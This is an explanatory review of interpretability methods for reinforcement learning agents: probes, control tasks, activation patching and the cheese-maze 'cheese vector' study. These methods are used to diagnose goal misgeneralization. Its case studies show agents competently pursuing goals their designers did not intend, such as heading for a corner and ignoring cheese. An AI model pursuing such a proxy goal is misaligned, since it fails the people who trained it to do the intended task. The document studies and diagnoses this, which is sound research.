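# Decoding environment state from the activations of trained reinforcement learning agents

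## Goals, beliefs and the inside of a game-playing agent

Decoding environment state is a technique from interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers take a program that has learned to play a game or find its way through a maze and record the numbers its network computes during play. They then train a small model, called a probe, to predict some fact about the game from those numbers, such as where the exit is or whether a door is open. If the probe's predictions are also accurate in situations that were not in its training data, the network's internal activity carries that fact in some form. Researchers can use the technique to find out why an agent failed to do what its designers trained it to do.

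Suppose designers train an agent to reach a red cross in a maze. In the training mazes, the cross is always near the top right corner, and the agent learns to reach it quickly. The designers then test the agent in a new maze, where the cross is in a side corridor halfway to that corner. The agent walks past the corridor, continues to the corner and stays there until time runs out.

Three explanations seem possible. The agent may not have detected the cross, because the network either never extracted that information from the image or lost it before choosing a move. It may have detected the cross but been unable to reach it, because it had never learned to turn into a side corridor. Or it may have been pursuing something else, such as the corner where the cross had happened to be.

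An agent may follow its usual route to the corner because it overlooks the cross, because it cannot make the turn, or because it seeks the corner. More episodes help distinguish these explanations up to a point. If the agent readily turns into side corridors that lead to the corner, it can probably make the turn. But an agent that does not register the cross and one that registers it and ignores it can behave identically in maze after maze.

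The problem is a general one for anybody who infers preferences from choices. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled a simulated diner who takes the long way round to a vegetarian café. The short way passes a donut shop, so the diner may be steering clear of temptation. If a noodle shop in the neighbourhood has closed, however, the diner may have set out for noodles without knowing it. Their method gives each candidate explanation θ, a bundle of beliefs, preferences and biases, a probability in the light of the observed actions a:

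P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

When two bundles make the actions equally likely, P(a | θ) is the same for both, so observing the actions does not change their relative odds from those given by the prior P(θ).

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, divide failures in much the same way for agents built on language models. Such an agent may represent its situation wrongly, prefer the wrong outcome, or have adequate information and preferences without these determining its move. The last kind of failure does seem to occur, since they describe three collisions with walls in which the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but chose it anyway.

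### Observation, action and reward

A reinforcement learning agent learns by acting and receiving a numerical score, called the reward. At each step, it gets an observation and picks an action. The environment then changes and returns a reward and the next observation. The state is the complete description of the game at that moment, and the observation may show all or only part of it.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies simple maze agents. Each episode takes place in a new maze of 8 by 8 cells. The agent observes a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and can move up, down, left or right, though moving into a wall has no effect. Reaching the goal object gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode. Every other step gives a reward of −0.1, and the episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. An agent that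 reaches the goal on its sixth move therefore receives 0.5 in total, while one that never reaches it receives −20.

The agent's policy, written π(a | o), gives the probability of each action a after an observation o. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting slightly less:

V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ], starting from state s, with γ between 0 and 1

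V(s) is the value of the state s under that policy. Many training algorithms have the network estimate this value as well as choose actions. The network in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) does both, with a policy output and a value output on top of shared layers. Training uses the value estimate to judge whether a move turned out better or worse than expected. During play, only the policy output selects moves, so a fact the network represents could affect the value estimate without affecting what the agent does.

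The designers never tell the agent its goal in this procedure. Reward shapes the network's weights during training, and any policy that collects the reward satisfies the training objective.

### Layers, channels and memory

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the output of the layer before. For images, agents mostly use convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small window of learned weights across its input, and at every position multiplies the weights by the numbers under the window and adds up the products. The results form a grid, with high values wherever the input resembles the pattern in the weights. A layer has many such windows, and each produces its own grid, called a channel.

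Each result keeps the position of its window, so the upper left of a channel corresponds to the upper left of the image. The match is only rough in later layers, which usually shrink the grid until one position covers a whole patch of the image. If a channel in the first layer happened to respond to red, it would be near zero across most of the maze and high at the red cross, but deeper channels are usually harder to interpret.

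The input can also be split into channels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) gave their agents a stack of 15-by-15 grids of ones and zeros instead of a picture, so the agents did not have to learn what a wall looks like.

A feedforward network computes each move from the current input alone. The agents of Langosco and colleagues were feedforward and received one frame at a time, so they had no record of anything that had left the screen. A recurrent network carries a set of numbers from one step to the next and updates them with each observation. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. Its network has three convolutional sections with 64, 128 and 128 channels, followed by a recurrent memory of 256 units and two small networks that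 produce the policy and the value estimate.

Memory matters when the observation leaves out part of the state. In theory the agent should then keep track of a belief state, the probability of each possible state given everything it has observed and done so far:

b_t = P(s_t | o₁, …, o_t, a₁, …, a_{t−1})

A belief state is a record of the environment's probable state, and the term does not imply consciousness or conviction. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an optimal policy needs nothing from the past except the belief state, but computing it exactly is intractable, so a trained network can hold an approximation at best.

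To record activations, researchers run the trained network with its weights fixed and save the numbers from a chosen layer at every step, which does not change how the agent plays. The 256-unit memory yields 256 numbers per step, and a layer with 128 channels of 8 by 8 positions would yield 8,192. With each set of numbers, researchers also record what was true in the game at that moment.

### Goal misgeneralization

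Goal misgeneralization usually refers to a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues define it for an agent that is trained on a reward R and then placed in an environment unlike those of training. It occurs if the agent earns little reward there because its behavior, though still capable, fits some other reward R′.

Training can fail to distinguish R from R′. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the substitute goal is also optimal for the true one. In a maze with cheese in the corner, for example, going to the corner and going to the cheese mean following the same path. On such levels reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the cheese to the corner, and arguably no reason to register the cheese at all. Two of the explanations can therefore both be true. The agent may head for the corner partly because its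 network never learned to detect the cheese.

To make "fits some other reward" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two accounts of a path τ. One treats the path as the work of an agent with some goal R, the other as the output of a device d, a fixed rule for turning inputs into moves:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)  and  p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

Here η is the prior weight on each goal or device. Low reward together with p_agent > p_device counts as goal misgeneralization. They tested this on paths they had constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that ran straight to the goal's old location, after the goal had moved, had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed. A path that wandered at random unless it reached a familiar route had a probability of about 0.07.

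So the formula distinguishes purposeful from aimless movement, at least in a toy case, though Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculations quickly become intractable in large environments. It has no term for what the network registered. An agent that goes to the goal's old location gets the same score whether it failed to notice the new position or noticed it and ignored it.

Shah and colleagues add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, they call it a failure of capability. They provisionally count a system as capable if it would need only a little further tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. They do not require the network to represent a goal internally.

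In their main example, an agent in a 3D world must visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it has learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the experimenters flip its view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which is a failure of capability. When they replace the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent shows goal misgeneralization by skilfully following that partner past every obstacle while collecting repeated penalties.

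Because of the added condition, the label applies only to agents that can perceive what they are meant to pursue as well as act skillfully. An agent whose network cannot tell a red cross from bare floor is not capable of fetching red crosses, however well it runs mazes, so calling its goal wrong would misdescribe the fault. Langosco and colleagues, however, introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in an unfamiliar place and navigates competently to the wrong position. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether this agent qualifies would depend on how quickly tuning could teach the network to recognize the coin, which nobody can tell from watching the agent run.

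Whether we label a failure as one of capability or of goals affects the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with two internal models, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions should fix some capability failures, but if the scoring is biased, they may also make the agent more effective at pursuing the wrong goal. The two kinds of failure will often be hard to separate in practice because a wrong goal can itself cause capability failures, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out.

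### Present, decodable, registered

Claims about what an agent "knows" often mix three statements of very different strength. The maze with the red cross can illustrate each one, with invented figures.

- A fact is present in the input if the observation settles it. The image contains a patch of red pixels at the cross, and this holds even for an untrained network that moves at random.

- A fact is decodable from the activations if a probe predicts it, on held-out data, better than a stated baseline. A probe names the cell with the cross in 90% of new mazes, where always guessing the commonest cell would succeed in 5%.

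- An agent registers a fact if it carries the fact internally in a form that its later computation uses. Researchers alter the activations as though the cross were in another cell, leave the image alone, and the agent walks to that other cell.

The sphere-visiting agent observes its past reward, so every penalty gives it information that it is visiting the spheres in the wrong order. Its behaviour does not reveal whether its network represents this information.

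Decoding information from a model's activations does not by itself show that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues found that the edits they tried on highly decodable activations gave them only limited control over their language model's actions. The model may not have used the information in that form, or the edits may have been the wrong ones.

An agent can also register the cross without pursuing it. It might use the cross's position only to avoid bumping into it. Showing that an agent registers the cross therefore rules out the explanation that it overlooked the cross, but researchers still have to choose between inability and a different goal. Agents with memory can also violate the order of the list, because a key that the agent saw three rooms ago is absent from the current image but may still be decodable from its recurrent activations.

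### Why games

Training and testing a decoder requires knowing the true state of the environment when the activations were recorded. For a robot in a kitchen, somebody would have to label thousands of video frames by hand, and would get some wrong. A game program already stores the positions of all objects because it uses them to draw the next frame.

In the grid world of Okcu and colleagues, four quantities describe everything that changes: the agent's two coordinates, whether it holds the key, and whether the door is open. With 39 walkable cells, the game has 142 valid states, and a planner can compute the best moves in each. Researchers can therefore check a probe's output against the true state and the agent's moves against the best ones.

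Games also let researchers remove complications. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, chose a fully visible grid so that the agent would not have to remember past observations, guess at hidden parts of the state, or trade off exploring against doing the task. Each of these could cause a failure that looks like a lack of goal-directedness. Researchers can also generate the same maze twice and move only the cross, so any difference in the activations or the agent's path comes from the cross's position.

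Even a perfect record of the environment's state does not include the agent's goal. The program stores the reward its designers wrote, but whether the trained policy pursues that reward is in dispute.

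## How probes work and what they can establish

Once researchers have recorded the activations h of one layer over many levels, together with the true value of some fact, such as which cell contains the red cross, they fit a classifier that predicts the fact from h. The simplest kind is linear:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W has one row of weights for each possible answer, so Wh + b gives every answer a score. The softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. Fitting the probe changes W and b but not the agent's own weights. The researchers then run the agent on levels not used in the fitting and count how often the probe's most probable answer is right.

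A global probe reads the whole layer and makes one prediction per step. A layer with 128 channels at each of 64 positions has 8,192 numbers, so a global probe that picks one of 64 cells needs 524,288 weights. A per-square probe reads only the 128 numbers at one position and predicts something about the matching square of the board. It applies the same weights at every position, so with five possible answers it needs only 640. With so few weights, it has little capacity to memorize levels, but it will miss any information about a square that the network stores at a different position. The probes in "Plans decoded from a Sokoban agent" are mostly per-square.

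### Scoring

Suppose a per-square probe predicts the direction from which the agent will enter each square, with a fifth label, NEVER, for squares it won't enter. If 90% of squares are labeled NEVER, a probe that always predicts NEVER is 90% accurate but provides no information about the agent's route.

Macro F1 penalizes this. For each label, precision (P) is how often the probe was correct when it used that label, and recall (R) is the share of squares with that label that the probe found.

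F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The probe that always predicts NEVER has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1 on that label, which gives an F1 of about 0.95. Its F1 is zero on the other four labels, so its macro F1 is about 0.19.

Another option is to measure how much of the gap between the majority baseline and perfection the probe closes:

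recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority)

An accuracy of 95% against a majority-class baseline of 90% gives a recovery of 0.05 / 0.10 = 0.5. But recovery does not depend on which labels the probe gets right. Suppose the four directions are equally common. One probe correctly labels half the squares of each direction, while another correctly labels every square of two directions and none of the other two. Both answer NEVER for all remaining squares. Both are 95% accurate with a recovery of 0.5, but the first has a macro F1 of about 0.73 and the second about 0.59.

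### Controls

Whether a probe's score is high or low depends on what else could have produced it. Belinkov (2021) raises this question with a hypothetical score of 87.8 in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language models.

A probe may score well by recognizing the level. Successive frames of an episode are nearly identical, so if researchers split frames at random between training and test data, the training data will contain close copies of most test frames. Holding out whole levels prevents this, but it doesn't help if the new levels share a regularity with the old ones. For example, if the cross is always near the top right corner, a probe can learn to predict "top right" without using any information about the cross, so some of the test levels must have the cross elsewhere.

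The observation baseline is the same probe trained on the raw input. If a weighted sum of pixels locates the red cross just as well, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network's processing added anything. For a per-square probe, a fair baseline should include the surrounding patch of the image, because the activations at one position also depend on neighbouring pixels.

Even a network with random weights can improve on that baseline, because its channels are arbitrary mixtures of the pixels and some of those mixtures will happen to be easy for a probe to use. Researchers therefore also probe an untrained copy of the network. The trained network sometimes scores only slightly higher. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained a linear probe to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. The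 probe was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network.

Hewitt and Liang suspected that probes were memorizing words, and designed control tasks to measure this. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained a second probe to predict these labels. The network cannot have learned random labels, so the second probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its label. They define selectivity as the first probe's accuracy on real parts of speech minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

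On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's slightly higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it found more in the network. Selectivity also distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which accuracy could not do. It was 31.4 on ELMo's second layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognizing words.

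Games have no vocabulary, so to build a control task for one, researchers must first decide what a probe might be memorizing. Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. Two more recent designs seem easier to adapt. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses the possibility that a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the sequence. One of its controls shuffles the true labels among all states at the same position, so that only position remains informative. In a game, researchers could shuffle the labels among all frames recorded at the same step, for example step 20.

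*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a control that moves whole trajectories of labels from one sequence to another, preserving how the labels change over time. On a task of tracking whether a count is odd or even, the control probes stayed close to the 50% expected by chance, while the real probes reached at least 99.97%. This version of the control looks more useful for agents, since most facts in a game change slowly and a probe could exploit that.

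Two papers raise problems with selectivity. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), control tasks are unlike real language because they give each word a single label, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb, so the best model for a control task just memorizes the labels. In the experiments in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes moved from a trained network to an untrained one, so it depends on the network as well as on the probe's capacity to memorize. Low selectivity is still a good reason to distrust a probe, but the exact value of selectivity is hard to interpret.

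Researchers can also limit the size of the probe. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose from 4.5 to 16.6 and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably help. Belinkov also reports the opposite advice, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. That advice is reasonable for testing whether the information is present at all, but a small probe is better for testing whether the next layer, which also begins by taking weighted sums, could easily use it.

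### Visible and hidden facts

The red cross is on the screen, and this limits what a successful probe can show. In a feedforward network, the activations are a fixed function of the current observation o. Two game states s that produce the same image also produce the same activations, so no layer can hold more information about the state than the image does:

I(s; h) ≤ I(s; o)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Processing can lose information about the cross but cannot create any. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a layer loses no information, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe may therefore be computing something that the agent's network never computes.

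For a visible fact, a probe tests whether the network has put the fact in a form that a simple classifier can use. A successful probe is weak evidence that the agent registers the fact, because that form may be a by-product of other processing. Belinkov describes experiments in which Ravichander and colleagues trained language models on data where some property never varied and so was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Similarly, a maze network that separates colours to find the walls might make a red cross easy to decode, even if the agent always ignores the cross.

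The observation baseline, a probe trained on the raw observations, is most useful when an observation determines a fact that a linear probe cannot easily extract from it. For example, an image of a maze determines the length of the shortest path to the exit, but a weighted sum of pixels will estimate it badly. If a linear probe predicts this length much better from the activations than from the pixels, and better than from the activations of an untrained network, training has probably led the network to do part of the calculation.

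A probe tests the agent's memory when it decodes a fact that is no longer visible, such as the location of a key seen three rooms ago. A probe trained on the current image should do no better than guessing, so if a probe trained on the recurrent activations succeeds, the network has retained the information. The hidden-automaton study in "Facts the agent can no longer see" relies on this comparison.

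The current image can still contain evidence about the past. An agent walking towards a locked door has probably picked up the key, and a probe could predict this from the agent's position. Researchers therefore need the observation baseline here too, and should attribute only the improvement over it to memory.

### When a probe fails

A probe can also miss information that the activations contain. Suppose two activations each take the value 1 or −1, and a door is open when they are equal and closed otherwise. The two values determine whether the door is open, but a threshold on a weighted sum can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. A probe with a small hidden layer could get all four. Hewitt and Liang found a milder case when they probed for grammatical links between words. A probe with a hidden layer was 92.3% accurate, against 89.0% for a simpler one, although it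 was also less selective. A probe may also fail because the information is in another layer or because it had too few training examples.

Anand, Racah and colleagues (2019) give an early example of probing trained agents in *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari*. They used annotated copies of the code for 22 games to find which of the Atari console's 128 bytes of memory hold object positions, the score and other variables. Most of the paper compares image encoders trained without reward, but in work described in an appendix, they fitted linear probes to agents trained for 50 million frames with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

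The probes did poorly on the agents' activations, with an average F1 of 0.27, compared with 0.38 on an untrained network's activations and 0.11 for always giving the most common answer. Tennis was the only game where they scored higher on the agents' activations than on the untrained network's.

| Game | Agent's mean score | F1, commonest answer | F1, untrained network | F1, trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
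| Pong | 21 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Breakout | 580.4 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Tennis | −4.3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.07 |

The Pong agent scored 21, the highest possible score, which it could hardly have done without responding to the ball. Yet the probe had a lower F1 on its activations than on an untrained network's. A low F1 therefore does not show that the agent lacked information about the ball. The score was likely low because the probe had to predict exact coordinates, with 256 possible values for each byte and no credit for a near miss. The agent does not need exact coordinates, because its policy output is a single linear layer on top of the probed activations. Those activations only have to make the right move easy to compute, perhaps by indicating whether the ball is above or below the paddle.

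The comparison suggests that training on reward can discard or rearrange details that random weights preserve. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent averaged a score of zero, probes could decode hardly anything after training. Anand and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they did not alter the activations to see what information the agents used.

### Decodability and performance

If agents need certain facts to play well, those facts might be easier to decode from the activations of better players. Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, criticized earlier work on decoding state variables, including that of Anand and colleagues, for never demonstrating such a link. They found a link when they probed for reward instead. Using image encoders trained without reward on nine Atari games, they probed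 for whether a reward occurred in the current state, then trained agents on top of the frozen encoders. The encoder with the lowest reward-probe F1 (52.7 out of 100) led to a typical score of 0.24, where 1 is human level, and the one with the highest (70.3) led to 0.96. This helps in choosing an encoder, but a reward probe does not identify which objects the network represents.

de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, tested the link for the state itself. Their agents solve a puzzle of eight sliding tiles on a 3-by-3 grid, in which each tile shows a piece of a photograph. The photograph changes from one episode to the next, drawn from a pool whose size the researchers control. A larger pool makes the tiles harder to recognize while the rules of the puzzle stay the same. After training, they froze the part of each network that processes the image and fitted a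 probe to predict the arrangement of the tiles.

Agents whose tile positions were easier to decode had generally learned faster. Across training methods and pool sizes, probe accuracy correlated negatively (r = −0.81) with the number of steps an agent needed to reach an 80% success rate. Among the PPO agents, probe accuracy fell from 99.8% with one photograph to 67.0% with twenty, while the steps needed rose from 1.75 million to the limit of 10 million.

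Much of this correlation could come from the size of the pool. More photographs make the tiles harder to identify and the whole task slower to learn, so the correlation would appear even if individual agents made little use of what the probe decodes. Algorithms with similar probe accuracy can also learn at very different speeds on the same pool. With five photographs, probe accuracy was 96.4% for PPO and 97.6% for SAC (soft actor-critic), but PPO needed 7.80 million steps and SAC 0.91 million. In the SAC agents, the value estimate shaped the image-processing layers and the training signal from the policy never reached them, so a fact could be decodable there because it helped to predict reward.

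The agents also failed almost completely on photographs from outside their pool. They may have lost track of the tiles, or they may have still identified them but no longer chosen the right moves. The success rate is consistent with both explanations, but probing the agents on the new photographs would help to distinguish them. If even a larger probe could not decode the tile arrangement, the first explanation would become more likely. If a probe could decode it, researchers would still have to find out whether the policy used it.

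### Changing the activations

According to Belinkov, a main limitation of probing is that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so the probe's accuracy cannot settle whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Researchers can settle this with an intervention, which changes the activations during a run.

In the maze with the red cross, a linear probe supplies the direction of the edit. To move the probe's answer from cell A to cell B, researchers add a multiple of the difference between the two cells' rows of W:

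h′ = h + α(w_B − w_A)

The number α sets the size of the edit. The rest of the network then runs as usual from h′. If the agent walks to B for many choices of B, its later computation evidently uses something close to what the probe decodes. If it stops or wanders instead, the edit may just have made it malfunction. Researchers should also check that edits of the same size in random directions don't send the agent to B.

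Researchers can also intervene by removing the information and checking whether performance suffers. Results from language models are mixed. In Belinkov's account, Giulianelli and colleagues adjusted a model's activations using a probe for whether a verb's subject was singular or plural, and the model got better at examples designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech, and found that removing a highly decodable property did not necessarily do much harm.

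Removing a fact from a network's activations is difficult because the network may store it in several directions at once. If researchers delete only the direction their probe found, later layers could use another, and performance would hold up even though the network relied on the fact. Elazar and colleagues therefore trained one probe after another and removed the direction each found. *Refit the Probe* likewise argues that ablating a single direction does not test whether a network needs the information.

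An intervention can also mislead by being too large. Suppose activations normally vary by about 2 along the direction for cell B, and this direction overlaps very slightly with the one that makes the agent turn left. If an edit of size 2 adds 0.1 to the score for "left", it raises the odds of turning left by about 10%. An edit of size 40 adds 2, which multiplies the odds by more than seven. If B is on the left, the agent will then seem to be heading for the cross, although the edit has only pushed it left. Very large edits also give the later layers inputs unlike any they had in training, so their response may be a poor guide to how the agent normally works. The evidence is therefore more convincing when an edit within the normal range of the activations is enough to change the agent's path.

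Activation patching avoids invented values by copying activations from a run on another input, such as the same maze with the cross in B. In an ordinary feedforward network, copying an entire layer proves nothing, because everything downstream depends on that layer and the agent is bound to act as if it had received the other image. The test becomes informative when researchers copy only part of the layer, such as a few channels that seem to carry the position of the cross. The copied channels then indicate B while the others may still indicate A, a combination that never occurs in normal play, so researchers should check that the agent can still navigate the maze after the patch.

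## The maze agent that sometimes ignores the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks in mazes much like the one with the red cross, except that the goal was a piece of cheese. The cheese was always in the top right square for the first network, somewhere in the top right 2×2 squares for the second, and so on up to 15×15. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied the 5×5 network.

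This network has 15 convolutional layers, 3.5 million parameters and no memory. At each step it receives a 64-by-64 colour image of the whole maze, and the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. The mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, and the agent always starts in the bottom left corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares. In training, reaching the cheese gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The cheese could be anywhere in the maze during the tests.

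The size of the training region affects what an agent needs to learn. When the cheese is always in the top right square, an agent can reach it without registering where it is. Turner, one of the paper's authors, found that an agent trained this way never went out of its way for cheese in other places. In the 5×5 setting, the agent must still find the cheese after reaching the region, so registering cheese near the corner was useful during training, but the agent got no practice with cheese elsewhere.

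### When the agent goes for the cheese

Mini and colleagues ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept those with what they call a decision square, where the agent has to choose between the path to the cheese and the path to the top right corner. They also dropped mazes with the cheese inside the training region, which left 5,239 runs. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. When it missed the cheese, it often went to the corner instead, though in some mazes it stopped before reaching the corner.

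To find out what the choice depended on, they fitted a logistic regression, which works like a linear probe with two possible answers. Its inputs were distances in the maze instead of activations:

P(reaches cheese) = σ(b − w₁·d(cheese, corner) − w₂·steps(decision square, cheese) − w₃·d(decision square, cheese))

Here d is the straight-line distance, "steps" counts moves along the path, and σ turns the total into a probability. All three weights were positive, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater. The regression predicted 82.4% of held-out runs correctly, compared with 71.4% for always predicting success. It closed about 38% of the gap to perfect prediction, using the recovery measure from the previous section.

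Surprisingly, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helps predict whether the agent pursues it. An agent that maximizes discounted reward should respond to how many steps away the cheese is, not to whether it is just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that being visually close to the cheese triggers the agent to pursue it.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. The two distances from the decision square have a correlation of 0.886, so their effects are hard to separate. Dropping the straight-line distance lowers accuracy only to 81.7%. Mini and colleagues also ran the regression on 13 of the 15 networks, and the weight on the straight-line distance was zero for three of them and had the opposite sign for one. They are more cautious about the effect in their appendix than in the main text. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more. Dropping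 it lowers accuracy to 75.9%, and its weight had the same sign for all 13 networks.

The researchers posted early results on a discussion forum before the paper came out, including a pair of mazes. In one, the agent makes a four-square detour to collect cheese on its way to the corner. In the other, it ignores cheese that is only two squares from its starting point but much further from the corner. Clumsy movement seems an unlikely explanation, since an agent that can make the longer detour can presumably walk two squares. The agent may have failed to register the cheese near its starting point, or it may have registered the cheese and gone to the corner anyway.

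Mini and colleagues describe this pattern as the pursuit of several goals, with the context determining which one the agent follows. A network that detects cheese less reliably the further the cheese is from the training region could produce the same statistics, so they had to look at the activations.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16 by 16 positions, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around a maze and looked at how each channel changed. In channel 55, the activations were positive at the cheese's position, typically around 0.6, and mostly slightly negative elsewhere. When the cheese moved, the positive patch moved with it. They found eleven channels that tracked the cheese like this.

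They found these channels by eye instead of training a probe. This avoids one of the problems in the previous section, because there is no fitted classifier that could have computed the cheese's position on its own. The approximate position is visible in a picture of a single channel.

However, inspecting channels by eye does not measure accuracy. The paper does not report how often the highest activation in channel 55 marks the cheese in new mazes, or whether this depends on where the cheese is. It also does not report what the same inspection would find in an untrained network, where some channels might also respond to the cheese's distinctive yellow. The evidence that these channels carry the cheese's position is therefore limited to example pictures and the effects of changing the channels' activations. Inspecting one channel at a time can also miss information spread across many channels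 without a visible pattern in any of them. A probe trained on all 128 channels might find it.

The interventions are stronger evidence that the agent detects the cheese than even a high probe score would have been, because the cheese is visible in every image.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

Mini and colleagues first used activation patching. They ran the agent in one maze and replaced the activations of the eleven channels with those from another maze. If these channels affect behaviour only by encoding the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes, even if all the walls are different. When the cheese is in different places, the agent should act in the first maze as if the cheese were where it is in the second.

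Across 200 mazes, patching in activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most probable action at a decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The position of the cheese therefore accounts for much of the effect. The changes in the other 11% may occur because the channels also carry some other information, or because mixing activations from two mazes slightly disturbs the network.

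The 40% counts any change in the preferred move, whether or not the agent went to the new position. It leaves out cases where the patch could not change the move, such as when the old and new positions lie in the same direction from the decision square.

In a second test, they measured how much patching changed the agent's action probabilities on average, over every free square in 30 mazes. This time they included a control with eleven other randomly chosen channels.

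| Patched channels | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, only the cheese-tracking channels had more effect when the cheese was in a different place. But the difference is small, and Mini and colleagues acknowledge that it should be larger if the channels carried only the cheese's position. They point out that an average over all squares can hide large changes at a few important ones.

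They then tried a much simpler edit, setting a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 at the position corresponding to a chosen part of the maze, without changing the image. The agent often walked to the chosen place and ignored the real cheese.

An activation of 5.5 is about nine times the usual value at the cheese, so the previous section's warning about large edits applies. But a push in one fixed direction could not explain the whole result, because the same edit at different positions sends the agent to different places.

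To measure the effect over whole mazes, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the agent was to take the direct path to each square after an edit that targeted it. For a path of t steps, they took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves:

P_path = [π(a₁ | s₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · … · π(a_t | s_t)]^(1/t)

In 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average of 0.647 over all squares. Editing all eleven channels, by setting one activation in each to +1.0, gave 0.695. The difference compounds with each step. An agent that makes the right move with probability 0.647 has a 1.3% chance of making ten right moves in a row, compared with 2.6% at 0.695. The edit to all eleven channels is also more convincing because a value of 1.0 is much closer to what channel 55 contains in normal play.

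Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also seeks cheese through mechanisms they did not find. This is plausible, but the edits may also have fallen short because a single raised activation poorly imitates the pattern that real cheese produces in the eleven channels.

The edits worked less well for squares far from the direct path to the top right corner, although they still made the agent more likely to go to those squares. The agent sometimes ignored the edited position, as it sometimes ignores real cheese.

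### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also tried to remove the cheese from the network's activations. They recorded the activations h at the same layer for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it, with the agent on its starting square both times. They called the difference the cheese vector and subtracted it at every step of a run:

v = h(with cheese) − h(without cheese)

h′ = h − v

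On the starting square, this just restores the activations for a maze without cheese, so the agent must act as if there were none. The result is informative only on other squares, where h is different but v stays the same.

Across 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector reduced the median probability of moving towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03, according to the researchers' forum post. The agent mostly went towards the top right instead. When the researchers added random numbers of similar size in one maze, the agent's moves became incoherent, so subtracting the cheese vector probably did more than damage the network.

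Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese at one location. In several mazes, subtracting it had the same effect on the agent's moves as deleting the cheese from the image, though in a few it did not. If the vector represented how much the agent wants cheese, adding it should make the agent pursue cheese more, but adding it had no effect. A vector from one maze should also work in another wherever the cheese is, but it worked only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

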